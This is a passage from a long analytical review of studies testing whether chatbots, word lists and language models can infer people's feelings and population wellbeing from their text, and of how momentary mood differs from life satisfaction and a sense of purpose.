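The most encouraging result comes from the small trial of PAIR, the companion chatbot. Participants described what had happened to them and rated their feelings before seeing any estimate. Quan and colleagues found that the chatbot's initial estimates correlated with participants' valence ratings at r = 0.669, with an average error of 1.2 points on the nine-point scale. Estimates from a word list correlated at 0.318 on the same accounts. The chatbot's staged reasoning about goals and expectations contributed little of the improvement over the word list,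 since the same language model without it reached 0.640.

Arousal was again much harder to infer. The correlation was 0.236, which accounts for less than 6% of the variation, and for the word list it was practically zero. Quan and colleagues also compared only whether each dimension was lower or higher, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 for valence and 0.15 for arousal, so PAIR could usually distinguish good feelings from bad ones, but not panic from gloom.

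The 0.669 is also a pooled correlation, like the 0.82 for Ana, Ben and Cleo. PAIR's notes on each user could help it estimate that person's usual position on the scale, which would raise the pooled correlation without improving how well it tracks that person's changes. The within-person correlation could be nearly as high or much lower.

In *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*, Džubur and Pejović (2025) used an app to record the text on 12 people's phone screens. After five minutes of continuous use, the app asked them to rate their valence and arousal. The researchers then gave a language model the text from those five minutes and asked it to predict the ratings. They compared its predictions with a baseline that guessed each person's average every time. The baseline contains no information about changes in mood, so software has to beat it to be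 useful for tracking those changes.

Of the ten people with usable text, GPT-5-nano did no better than a constant guess for seven on valence and eight on arousal, with either way of prompting it. The sentiment of the text had a correlation of 0.143 with reported valence, explaining about 2% of the variation, and 0.004 with reported arousal. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger one might do better. But the text was mostly what people were reading on apps such as Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, which doesn't necessarily reflect how they felt, and the app that collected the text ignored messaging services by default.

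*Feeds Don't Tell the Whole Story* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and Kasaei, 2026) compared emotion inferred from the posts of 105 Persian-speaking users of X, formerly Twitter, with friends' ratings of how happy, sad, angry, neutral or intensely emotional each user had recently been. The similarity was 76% for tweets and 29% for images. The paper calls the friends' ratings "real-life" emotions, but they measure how users seemed to others rather than how users said they felt. The study also compares each user's overall mix of emotions, so it cannot show whether the tweets turned sad when the user did.

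The 76% similarity score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a high score is easy to get when friends spread their ratings fairly evenly. The score is 100% minus the sum of the differences between the mix of emotions in the tweets and the mix in the friends' ratings. The friends' ratings averaged 24% happiness, 18% sadness, 20% neutral, 14% anger and 23% intense emotion. Guessing 20% for every category without reading any tweets would score about 84% against that average, while the average mix in the tweets scores about 79%. Individual users differ from the average, so the tweets may still carry some information.

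A facial-expression model classified 48% of the emotion in users' photos as happiness, twice the share that friends reported. The model may have made mistakes, but people also tend to post photos of themselves smiling. The smiles that Poh and colleagues recorded are less affected by this selection because nobody posed for them.

Users' ratings of how well the software understands them can't replace these comparisons. About 93% of the participants in the study of X users rated its analysis of their emotions as accurate. PAIR's users also rated it highly for understanding, but their ratings had almost no relationship to the size of its errors (correlations of −0.01 for valence and 0.03 for arousal). They never saw the numerical estimates. They felt understood because the chatbot asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice, which a chatbot can do even when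 it is quite wrong about how upset someone is.

### When the inference works

In PAIR, people described an event and rated their feelings on the spot, so their words and ratings were about the same thing. They were also trying to be understood. Maria's posts meet neither condition. She may post sincerely about a film while worrying about her mother.

Prompting may explain why studies of speech disagree. Massachi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people talked for three minutes on a topic of their choice, with some encouragement to talk about themselves. LIWC scores for those talks correlated with the speakers' self-reported affect at 0.24 to 0.29. Sun and colleagues found no such link in the everyday speech they recorded, which included ordering food and arranging to meet. The experiment compared people with one another, so the two studies are not strictly comparable,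 but the difference fits the idea that emotion words are more informative when people are talking about themselves.

Agreement also seems to depend on how much the speaker cares about the topic. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each recording from 1 to 5 for personal significance, considering factors such as whether the content was real or hypothetical. For monologues that scored 5, the same model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' ratings at a CCC of 0.8. The CCC was 0.49 at level 4 and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. It varied less in the acted conversations, from about 0.7 at the highest level of significance to 0.25 at the lowest.

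This would be useful if it were reliable, because a system could ignore the traces it is likely to misread. But nobody asked the speakers what was significant to them. The model that made the best predictions also assigned the significance scores, and the researchers checked a random 10% of those scores only for obvious errors. The model may have scored a monologue as more significant partly because the emotion in it was easy to read.

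Differences in the range of feelings may also be part of the explanation. If the top level of significance includes weddings and bereavements while the bottom level includes small talk, feelings will vary much more at the top, and agreement tends to be higher when feelings vary more. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but feelings could still vary more at the top, since very good and very bad events would cancel out in that correlation. Much of what people post is closer to small everyday events than to a bereavement.

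Audience also affects how well posts match feelings, more so for some people than others. Panger found that Facebook posts were a worse guide to negative feelings for people who were conscientious, worried about what they posted or paid close attention to what others expected of them. On Twitter, posts were a better guide for people who were more depressed, neurotic or introverted, possibly because they used the platform as an outlet. On average, Facebook posts were more positive than people's daily emotions, while tweets were more negative.

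Self-presentation probably varies over time, so it can distort a score that follows one person. A constant bias of this kind would do little harm to such a score. But if Maria posts freely on good days and hides her feelings on bad ones, her score will hardly move when her mood falls. A network that relied on such scores would give its most guarded users the least protection, and they would have no way of knowing.

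Many users will write nothing, which leaves no language to score. Sun and colleagues could analyse language only for periods in which students had spoken enough. Students rated their positive emotion at 3.62 out of 5 on average in those periods, compared with 3.46 across all their reports. Their negative emotion was slightly lower in those periods, so the unhappier hours were more likely to drop out of the data. Massachi and colleagues also discarded mood reports with no message sent around the same time. PAIR could make an estimate only after a user chose to open the app and describe something. The published accuracy figures therefore don't cover the hours in which people were silent.

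The number of words students spoke predicted their positive emotion better than any of LIWC's emotion scores did, with a coefficient of 0.20. They may have talked more because they felt good, or felt good because they had company. Maria's network could use how much she writes as a signal, but people also stop posting because they are on holiday, asleep or enjoying dinner with friends. If the network treated more words as more happiness, it would be measuring engagement again.

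### Can people report their own feelings?

All of this assumes that people's ratings are right, and some certainly aren't. One participant in the phone-screen study reported almost exactly neutral feelings every time, probably to dismiss the question quickly, though possibly because of a very even temper. Džubur and Pejović left this person out of some of their charts. People also use scales differently. Across 36 emotions, Panger's Facebook correlations between posts and daily life averaged 0.60, but the average fell to 0.39 after correcting for people's tendency to rate everything high or low.

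People may not know how they feel. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports, bodily measures and behaviour often agree only weakly about emotion, and that word use might reflect aspects of emotion that people are unaware of. If so, the software's inference could differ from a person's self-report without being wrong.

Random error in the ratings cannot explain the weakest results, though. If errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

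observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the score)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. For changes within a person, Sun and colleagues estimated the reliability of their two-question measure of positive emotion at 0.84. If the software's score had no random error, the observed correlation could still reach √0.84, or about 0.92. Even if half the variation in the phone users' valence ratings were noise, the correlation of 0.143 would rise only to about 0.20. Noise in the ratings matters more for good results than for bad ones, and PAIR's true correlation for valence is probably somewhat higher than the observed 0.669.

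Noisy ratings also would not explain why the results for valence and arousal differ so much, unless people are much worse at reporting arousal. That is possible, because "How activated do you feel?" is an odder question than "How good do you feel?", and some people may answer it by how strongly they feel rather than how energetic they are. None of these studies shows whether the problem lies in the software or the question, but either way a network could not rely on the estimate to tell whether it was calming or agitating its users.

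Most validation studies still use self-report as the standard because they are meant to measure felt affect, and the person feeling it has the most direct access to it. The alternatives measure something else. Elahimanesh and colleagues asked friends instead, to avoid people's bias about themselves, but friends can report only what they perceive, and the researchers recommend adding self-reports collected at the same time as the posts.

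Trusting the software over Maria's own account would require independent evidence that the software is closer to the truth. Sun and colleagues had an independent measure, the ratings of assistants who listened to the recordings. The assistants' ratings of positive emotion followed the students' self-reports and had no detectable relationship with LIWC's emotion scores. For negative emotion, the assistants agreed with the students at 0.16 and with LIWC's count of angry words at 0.09.

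## Whether inferred emotion matches wellbeing surveys of populations

A score that is nearly useless for one person may still work for a country, because individual errors can cancel out in an average. Facebook's index and the Twitter hedonometer both relied on this. Researchers test such an index against surveys about people's moods or lives. They can check whether it ranks places as a survey does or whether it tracks a survey of one population over time, and an index can pass one test but fail the other.

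### What averaging does to errors

Suppose Maria's mood depends partly on events that affect the whole country, such as a lockdown, and partly on her own day. From day to day, the shared part has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and the private part has a variance of 9. Software scores her mood with a random error whose variance is 90. Her mood then has a variance of 10 and her score a variance of 100, so the two correlate at √(10/100), or about 0.32.

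Suppose the scores of 1,000 people like Maria are averaged and compared with the average mood of 1,000 others who answer a survey. Averaging divides the variance of the private parts and the errors by 1,000 but leaves the shared part intact. The average mood then has a variance of 1.009 and the average score a variance of 1.099, so they correlate at 1/√(1.009 × 1.099), or 0.95. The correlation is high because averaging removes almost everything except the part of mood that everyone shares, even though the software infers Maria's own mood no more accurately than before.

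Averaging cancels out people's errors only if those errors are independent. Averaging over more people doesn't remove an error that everyone in a place shares, and such an error can even reverse the correlation. Here are four invented people in two regions.

| | Life rating (0 to 10) | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
| Region A, first resident | 6 | 4% |
| Region A, second resident | 7 | 5% |
| Region B, first resident | 7 | 2% |
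| Region B, second resident | 8 | 3% |

Suppose that in each of two regions, happier residents use more positive words. Region A has an average life satisfaction of 6.5, and 4.5% of its residents' words are positive. Region B's averages are 7.5 and 2.5%, so the happier region uses fewer positive words. Residents of region A use more positive words than equally happy residents of region B, perhaps because it is considered polite there. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that happier people use fewer positive words, which is false in both regions. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy.

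Following one region over time avoids the problem as long as local habits stay the same. If everyone in region A became one point happier and the pattern in the table held, its share of positive words would rise from 4.5% to 5.5%.

### Comparing US counties

In the United States, some word-count measures of emotion have correlated with wellbeing surveys in the wrong direction. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion geolocated tweets with 1.73 million Gallup survey responses, all from 2009 to 2015, across 1,208 counties with at least 300 respondents each. Residents of counties with more positive tweets tended to report lower life satisfaction. The correlation was −0.21 for LIWC's positive-emotion list and −0.27 for LabMT, the list behind the hedonometer. Both measures also correlated negatively with reported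 happiness and positively with reported sadness. LIWC's list of negative words correlated with the survey in the expected direction.

A few very common words caused much of the mismatch. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words LIWC counted, and all three were more common in counties with lower wellbeing and lower incomes. People write "lol" when amused, but also to flirt, soften a remark or be sarcastic. When Jaidka and colleagues removed these three words, LIWC's correlation with reported happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT raised its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Both correlations were then positive, but the corrected lists still accounted for less than 3% of the variation between counties.

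The misleading positive words were most common in the South and Southeast. Some of the misleading negative words, such as "frustrating" and "critical", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more. An index of county income and education correlated at −0.40 with LIWC's positive score and at 0.59 with life satisfaction. The word-list scores therefore reflected differences in how people in richer and poorer counties write. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the associations between language and wellbeing shrank considerably, and some of the reversed ones were no longer significant.

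Machine learning did much better. Jaidka and colleagues trained models to predict a county's survey results directly from its tweets, and the predictions correlated with the survey at 0.51 to 0.64. These models had an advantage because they learned from the same sort of data that the researchers tested them on. Models built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted wellbeing in 2015 and 2016 only slightly less well.

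But a model can predict a county's wellbeing without detecting anyone's emotions. Words such as "taxes", "penalty" and "mortgages" sound unpleasant, yet people in prosperous places use them more, so the trained models count them as signs of higher wellbeing. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate survey results for unsurveyed counties. However, the index of income and education would already give a decent estimate, and the controls reduced the trained models' associations too. Some of the models still explained differences in happiness that income and education did not.

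Jaidka and colleagues also gave the survey questions to 2,321 Facebook users who shared their posts. LIWC's positive score correlated with the users' wellbeing at about 0.04, close to zero but with the opposite sign from the county result. The trained models' scores again correlated in the expected direction, all below 0.25. Both the LIWC and trained-model correlations are between-person.

### Following one population over time

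The strongest agreement between inferred affect and a survey comes from 20 days in Austria. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that the online newspaper *Der Standard* placed under its articles in November 2020. The survey asked readers whether they felt positive or negative about the previous day, and it received 268,128 answers. The researchers scored hundreds of thousands of comments in the newspaper's forum with a German version of LIWC and a trained classifier, then averaged the two scores. This average correlated with the daily share of positive answers at 0.93. Day-to-day changes in the text score accounted for about 70% of the variation in day-to-day changes in reported mood.

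Twenty days is a short series, and the effective number of observations is smaller still, because each day's text score averaged three days of comments. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Austria was in a pandemic lockdown, so a large part of people's mood was probably shared. The survey respondents had just been reading the same newspaper as the commenters. Pellert and colleagues had also removed "love", "good", "LOL" and a few other words from LIWC's positive list before they began, based on the American county results.

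Tweets from Austria provided a harder test, since most of their writers had probably never seen the survey. The researchers found a correlation of 0.63 in the analysis they had publicly registered in advance. The correlation rose to 0.71 when they included accounts with more followers, and to 0.90 when they also compared each day's survey with the next day's tweets. A delay is plausible, because news may take a day to spread from a newspaper's readers to Twitter. But the researchers chose the delay after seeing the data, so 0.63 is the safer figure.

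Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, compared over 1.5 billion British tweets from a two-year period with a weekly survey by the pollster YouGov, in which about 2,000 people reported their moods over the past week. Before analysing any data, they publicly registered their hypotheses and methods for two periods. The tweets and survey answers for the first period, up to October 2020, already existed. Those for the second did not exist yet, so the hypotheses for that period were real predictions. The table shows the weekly correlations.

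| Survey answer | Method | Up to October 2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Happy | Classifier | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The higher correlations between the survey and the tweets are respectable. For comparison, Garcia and colleagues point out that weekly US election polls taken in parallel correlated with each other at 0.66 for support for Joe Biden and 0.53 for support for Donald Trump. But the correlations for fear, which were the highest in the first period, were much lower in the second. The first period included the start of the pandemic, when fear rose sharply in both the survey and the tweets. A single large event can produce a high correlation even if the score tracks smaller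 changes poorly.

The count of positive words, the closest thing in the table to a simple cheerfulness score, failed the prediction test completely. In Austria, the positive list did well, but the negative list had a correlation of only 0.03 on the newspaper's forum. Researchers evidently can't assume that a method that works in one language or on one platform will work in another.

*Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024) trained separate language model adapters on each week's tweets from 21,576 British users, covering 35 weeks around the first lockdown. It then compared the probabilities that each week's model assigned to the answers to YouGov's mood question. The results for happiness, sadness and fear followed the survey well, but optimism moved strongly in the opposite direction, as it did with a conventional emotion classifier,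 possibly because people encourage one another most when things look bad. Both methods also detected a burst of fear around early June 2020 that doesn't appear in the survey, so a platform that used either one as an alarm would have had a false alarm that week.

All of these comparisons concern mood. Metzler, Pellert and Garcia (2022), in *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19*, also tested life satisfaction, which YouGov began asking about weekly in April 2020. They subtracted negative from positive emotion words in British tweets and averaged the result over four weeks. This average correlated with life satisfaction at 0.38 up to October 2020 and at 0.56 afterwards. These correlations are better than the county results might suggest, which fits the idea that stable local habits distort the results less when researchers follow one place over time. But Metzler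 and colleagues caution that the series is too short for strong conclusions about life satisfaction, because it changes slowly.

### Comparing countries

Local habits also affect comparisons between countries, as do differences in language. Sarracino, Greyling and colleagues (2023), in *A year of pandemic*, tested a Twitter index called Gross National Happiness (unrelated to Facebook's index of the same name) in ten countries during 2020. They report that its ranking of countries did not differ significantly from rankings based on surveys. Its correlations with other measures of wellbeing were in sensible directions but weren't significant. With ten countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so it is hard to distinguish a good index from a mediocre one with these data. In four European countries, it was unclear whether the index matched survey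 measures over time.

The index put France last, at 6.29 out of 10, just behind South Africa at 6.34, although unemployment was 8% in France and 29% in South Africa. The French may have been unhappier, but their score may also partly reflect a national tendency to complain or the effects of translation, since the researchers used software to translate all non-English tweets into English before scoring them.

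Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026), in *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, ran a more informative test. They used an international version of the index that *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) describes for the United States, in which language models classify tweets by whether they express happiness, life satisfaction, depression and many other aspects of a good or bad life. They tested whether the online measures agree with one another and, separately, whether they agree with what people say in surveys.

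To answer them, they estimated a factor for each source, meaning a single unobserved quantity that accounts for what several indicators have in common. An indicator's loading is its correlation with the factor. Across 30 countries, the online indicators had these loadings:

- happiness: 0.993
- life satisfaction: 0.946
- inner peace: 0.920
- depression: −0.997
- anxiety: −0.983

The indicators agreed almost perfectly. In the World Values Survey, the loadings were 0.68 for happiness, 0.96 for life satisfaction and 0.73 for a sense of choice and control.

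The correlation between the online factor and the survey factor was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.58, so it wasn't significantly different from zero. For religiosity, the correlation was 0.58, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.77. For physical health, the researchers used a different survey and compared 32 countries. The correlation was 0.50 when they averaged each country's results over the years but 0.23 when they kept the years separate.

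Agreement among the five online indicators does not by itself show that they are accurate. All five come from the same models applied to tweets from the same users, so any bias in who posts or in how a country expresses itself can affect them together. The agreement may even be too close. In a one-factor model, the implied correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, which for happiness and life satisfaction is 0.94 online but only 0.65 in the survey. Across countries, then, survey respondents distinguish the two more than the online measures do. However, *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) reports that the same online index shows opposite rural-urban patterns for happiness and life satisfaction across US counties.

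Iacus and colleagues suggest that the match is weak partly because the online factor includes depression and anxiety, whereas the survey factor includes a sense of control. This difference probably doesn't explain much. The online indicators are so alike that dropping depression and anxiety would barely change how the factor ranks countries, and the survey factor follows life satisfaction closely.

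The religiosity result suggests that Twitter's unusual users don't fully explain the weaker agreement on wellbeing either, since the same kind of sample agreed fairly well with the survey on religiosity. People may declare their faith online much as they would to an interviewer, but talk about their happiness differently. With so few countries, however, the intervals for wellbeing and religiosity overlap, and the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

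### Who posts

Averaging many posts reduces random error but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. For example, if a town has 90 contented residents who post once a week and ten unhappy ones who post 20 times a week, the unhappy residents make up 10% of the town but write 200 of its 290 weekly posts, or 69%. Collecting posts for ten years would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Averaging each person's posts first would remove it, but wouldn't help if some of the unhappy residents never posted.

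Jensen raised several such objections to an earlier study that ranked US states and cities by the happiness of their tweets. The study used only tweets tagged with a location, about 1% of the total, and people who tag their tweets differ from those who don't. People may also tag their tweets more often in some circumstances than in others. The study also counted visitors' tweets towards the happiness of the place they were visiting, so a place full of holidaymakers could look happier than its residents are.

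Researchers can correct for some of this. Men wrote over 60% of the British tweets where the writer's gender was known, so Garcia and colleagues scored men and women separately and gave them equal weight. Jaidka and colleagues reweighted both their tweets and their survey responses to match each county's population by age, gender, income and education. This changed their correlations by no more than 0.10, so the reversed signs did not come mainly from the demographics of Twitter users. But reweighting can't correct for a difference in mood between people who post and demographically similar people who don't.

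The Austrian survey gives some evidence that emotion in comments can also reflect the mood of people who don't post. Anyone who read the newspaper could answer the survey without an account, and active users' comments still tracked the average mood of those who answered. However, that average includes only readers who chose to respond, and 20 days is too short to show whether the match lasts as a platform's users change.

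### Monitoring a population and ranking a feed

These results support a limited kind of monitoring. A platform could regularly survey its own users and use inferred affect to estimate what happens between surveys, much as the comments on *Der Standard* could fill in a missing day. It would do better to compare its users with their own past than with other regions or language groups, since Metzler and colleagues also conclude that such measures may be better suited to tracking changes over time. The survey would have to continue, because a score can lose its accuracy, as the fear score did in Britain, or rise because unhappy users have left. The method is most useful for sudden events that affect everyone, and would be much more likely to miss a decline that is slow or confined to a small group.

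None of this justifies using the score to rank Maria's feed. In the example of the 1,000 people, even a perfect measure of the national mood would correlate with her own mood at only 0.32, because most changes in her mood are not shared across the country. The measure also couldn't show which post would benefit her, because the national mood on any given day is the same whichever post the network puts first. Ranking posts requires an estimate of how each would affect Maria, and none of these studies estimated the effect of showing people any content.

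Some of what makes an emotion score useful for measuring a country would make it inaccurate for individual users of a feed. Garcia and colleagues found that British tweets containing sad words were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. They suggest that people on Twitter report the feelings of those around them, which could help explain why tweets by an unrepresentative group follow the mood of the whole population. This helps a national index because it captures the feelings of people who never post. But if Maria writes that her sister is heartbroken, the network would record the sadness as hers rather than her sister's.

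## How momentary affect differs from life satisfaction and a sense of purpose

Even if Maria's network could infer her mood without error, its designers would still need the second premise, that her momentary feelings amount to her wellbeing or at least track it, to conclude that a more cheerful feed makes her better off. Researchers can use surveys to test whether feelings track wellbeing, but no survey can settle whether they amount to it.

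### The three constructs and their instruments

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia as valuable in themselves and recommends measuring all three. Life satisfaction is the most common form of life evaluation, but people can also evaluate a single part of life, such as work. The OECD defines eudaimonia as the feeling of living well, which includes finding one's activities worthwhile and feeling competent, autonomous and able to grow.

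| Construct | Instrument | What people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Experience sampling | How they feel right now, several times a day |
| Affect | Day reconstruction | How each episode of the previous day felt |
| Affect | Questions about yesterday | How much of the day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from 0 to 10 |
| Life satisfaction | Single question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", from 0 to 10 |
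| Life satisfaction | Cantril ladder | Where their life stands between the worst (0) and best (10) possible for them |
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction With Life Scale | How far they agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal |
| Eudaimonic wellbeing | Single question | How worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are, from 0 to 10 |

Experience sampling comes closest to recording feelings as they occur, but it interrupts people. Day reconstruction is less demanding. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as the commute or dinner, and rate each one. The OECD (2025) describes French and Italian time-use diaries that use a scale from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Researchers can weight each rating by the length of the episode. For example, six hours of work rated −1 and two hours with friends rated +2 give an average of (6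 × −1 + 2 × 2) / 8 = −0.25. This is a slightly unpleasant day on average, although the person may remember it fondly because of the time with friends.

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) explains to interviewers that the life-satisfaction question seeks a considered evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state. The question about worthwhile activities is harder to ask well because in some languages the translation made people think of their achievements, or of whether their actions were futile.

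The OECD's first guidelines, from 2013, recommended five core questions. Two covered life satisfaction and worthwhile activities, and three asked how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The 2025 edition keeps the first two but replaces the three affect questions with one about pain over the past week. The OECD still considers the old questions valid, but it moved them to an optional module for two reasons. The previous day may have been unusual for any one person, so the questions need a sample of at least 2,000 people and preferably 5,000. Affect also has too many dimensions for one question to represent, and pain is only an example of a dimension that works well alone. For a survey with room for a single question, the OECD recommends life satisfaction. Maria's network would instead measure only affect, as a single number.

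### How closely the measures agree

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. People rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. Each affect measure had a correlation with the ladder smaller than 0.31, so each accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how people rated their lives.

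One day is a noisy sample of someone's mood, which lowers these correlations. Suppose the affect measure had a reliability of 0.4 and the ladder 0.7 (invented figures). An observed correlation of 0.3 would then imply a true one of 0.3 / √(0.4 × 0.7), or 0.57. Someone's usual mood may therefore be a fair guide to their life satisfaction even though their mood on a given day, which is what a feed would act on, is a poor one. The correlations may also be inflated. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, points out that summing up how one felt over a past period takes much the same kind of judgement as evaluating one's life, which could make the two measures agree more than feelings and evaluations do.

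The measures also respond to different things. Each figure in the table below shows how strongly a circumstance is associated with an outcome, relative to high income (a household income of at least $4,000 a month). A positive figure means a better outcome for the person, so in the middle column it means less worry and sadness.

| Circumstance | Positive affect | Worry and sadness | Cantril ladder |
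|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Children at home | 0.08 | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| Caring for an adult | −0.49 | −1.02 | −0.25 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −3.41 | −0.78 |
| No social contact yesterday | −7.13 | −2.10 | −0.75 |

People reported more positive affect at weekends than on weekdays, by about as much as high earners did over low earners, but they rated their lives no higher. College graduates showed the reverse pattern. If the feed affected Maria the way a Saturday does, she would feel better but rate her life no higher. The figures for headaches and solitude probably exaggerate the contrast between feelings and life ratings, because respondents reported headaches and time alone for the same day as their feelings.

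A sense of purpose differs from both momentary affect and life satisfaction. The OECD reports that measures of worth and meaning are statistically distinguishable from life satisfaction, and that a lowered sense of meaning predicts the onset of chronic conditions four years later. Mathew White and Paul Dolan added questions about thoughts to a day-reconstruction survey in 2009. Respondents rated work and time with their children as relatively low in pleasure but still rewarding, so a program that scored only pleasantness would have rated both low.

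### Income

The best-known evidence that feelings and life satisfaction can differ concerns income. Kahneman and Deaton found that life satisfaction, measured on the ladder, rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with a similar rise. People with household incomes above $120,000 placed themselves 0.23 steps higher than people with $90,000 to $120,000. Positive affect, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed between these groups by only 0.0035, which was not statistically significant. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that emotional wellbeing stops improving at an income of about $75,000, while life satisfaction continues to rise.

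In an experience-sampling study, Killingsworth used an app to ask 33,391 employed US adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, and collected over 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average affect rose with log income about as steeply above $80,000 (a slope of 0.110) as below it (0.109). But income correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with momentary affect (0.09). The participants were volunteers, although their incomes were distributed much like those in the US census.

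The two sides then collaborated on *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), which attributed much of the disagreement to the Gallup questions, because most people could give the happiest answers. Among high earners, average positive affect was 89% of the maximum. The paper compares the questions to a dementia test on which nearly all healthy people get full marks. The test can distinguish mild dementia from severe but cannot rank healthy people. Similarly, the Gallup questions measured degrees of unhappiness. When the three researchers reanalysed the experience-sampling data, they found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 beyond it, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster with income above $100,000 than below.

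A sentiment score that records only the most likely class has the same ceiling. It could show that Maria had become unhappy, but not that she had gone from content to delighted.

Even the narrower plateau is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the reanalysis took its $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bend fitted no clearly better than a straight line. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the analysis compares different people at different incomes without adjusting for anything else about them. It therefore cannot show how a raise would affect an unhappy person, who might not stay near the bottom of the happiness distribution.

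Life satisfaction and happiness both rise with log income, so the claim that money buys satisfaction but not happiness does not hold in its original form. Income is, however, more strongly related to satisfaction. In Killingsworth's data, it accounts for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction and less than 1% of the variation in average affect. Median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between people with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Other data suggest a wider gap. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports a strong relation between income and life evaluation but hardly any between income and experienced wellbeing, and *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites time-use studies in the United States and Germany that found no relation between income and daily happiness. These studies sampled far fewer moments per person than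 Killingsworth did, and the resulting noise can shrink a small correlation to almost nothing.

### Life events and adaptation

People often react strongly to a change in their lives and then get used to it, which psychologists call adaptation. Kahneman and Deaton use adaptation to explain why the effects of income look so small. If two people whose incomes have differed by $100,000 for years swapped places tomorrow, one would feel joy and the other misery, but their wellbeing differs much less than those reactions suggest. A mood score taken soon after an event can therefore overstate how much the event will matter later. Maria's network would score her next post, which she might write minutes after seeing the post it ranked.

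Life satisfaction seems to respond more consistently to major events than affect does. In 2012 Maike Luhmann and colleagues pooled 188 publications that followed people through events such as marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth and unemployment. For most events, the effects on life satisfaction were stronger than those on affect and varied less from sample to sample. People adapted to some events more than others, so there is no general rule that everyone returns to their original level of wellbeing.

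Lotteries provide the clearest test because chance decides who gets the money. Arslan cites a study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini as better evidence of cause and effect than the income surveys. They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The study shows that a lasting improvement in life satisfaction need not bring an equal improvement in mood, but it doesn't show how winners felt from moment to moment, because it measured happiness with an ordinary survey question.

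Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that, because people adapt to changes in their lives, chatbots tuned to give them momentary boosts may not improve their lives for long. Some trials have raised mood without longer-run gains. But a benefit may outlast the good feeling it brings. If Maria moves from insecure work to a permanent job, she may be no more cheerful a year later. She might still say that the job was the best thing to have happened to her in years, and she would be upset to lose it. Whether the job is still doing her good depends on what wellbeing is taken to be.

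### Happier cities and more satisfied countryside

Using software to measure happiness and life satisfaction separately can lead to opposite conclusions about where people are better off. *Two Americas of Well-Being* used a language model to classify 2.6 billion geolocated tweets. For each construct, a tweet scored −1 if negative, 0.5 if somewhat positive, 1 if positive and 0 if it didn't express that construct. The researchers averaged the scores by county and year from 2014 to 2022 and compared them with a nine-code government scale that runs from the most urban counties to the most rural.

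More rural counties had higher expressed life satisfaction but lower expressed happiness, both in the simple averages and in models that held income, voting, the year and the other indicator constant. In those models, each step towards the rural end of the scale raised the probability of a positive life-satisfaction score by 1.4 percentage points and lowered the probability of a positive happiness score by 0.7 points. Over all eight steps, that comes to a rise of roughly 11 points and a fall of roughly 5.

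The correlation between the two scores across counties also fell, from 0.81 in 2014 to 0.44 in 2022. A company that tested in 2014 whether expressed happiness was a good proxy for expressed satisfaction might reasonably have concluded that it was, but by 2022 the proxy was much worse.

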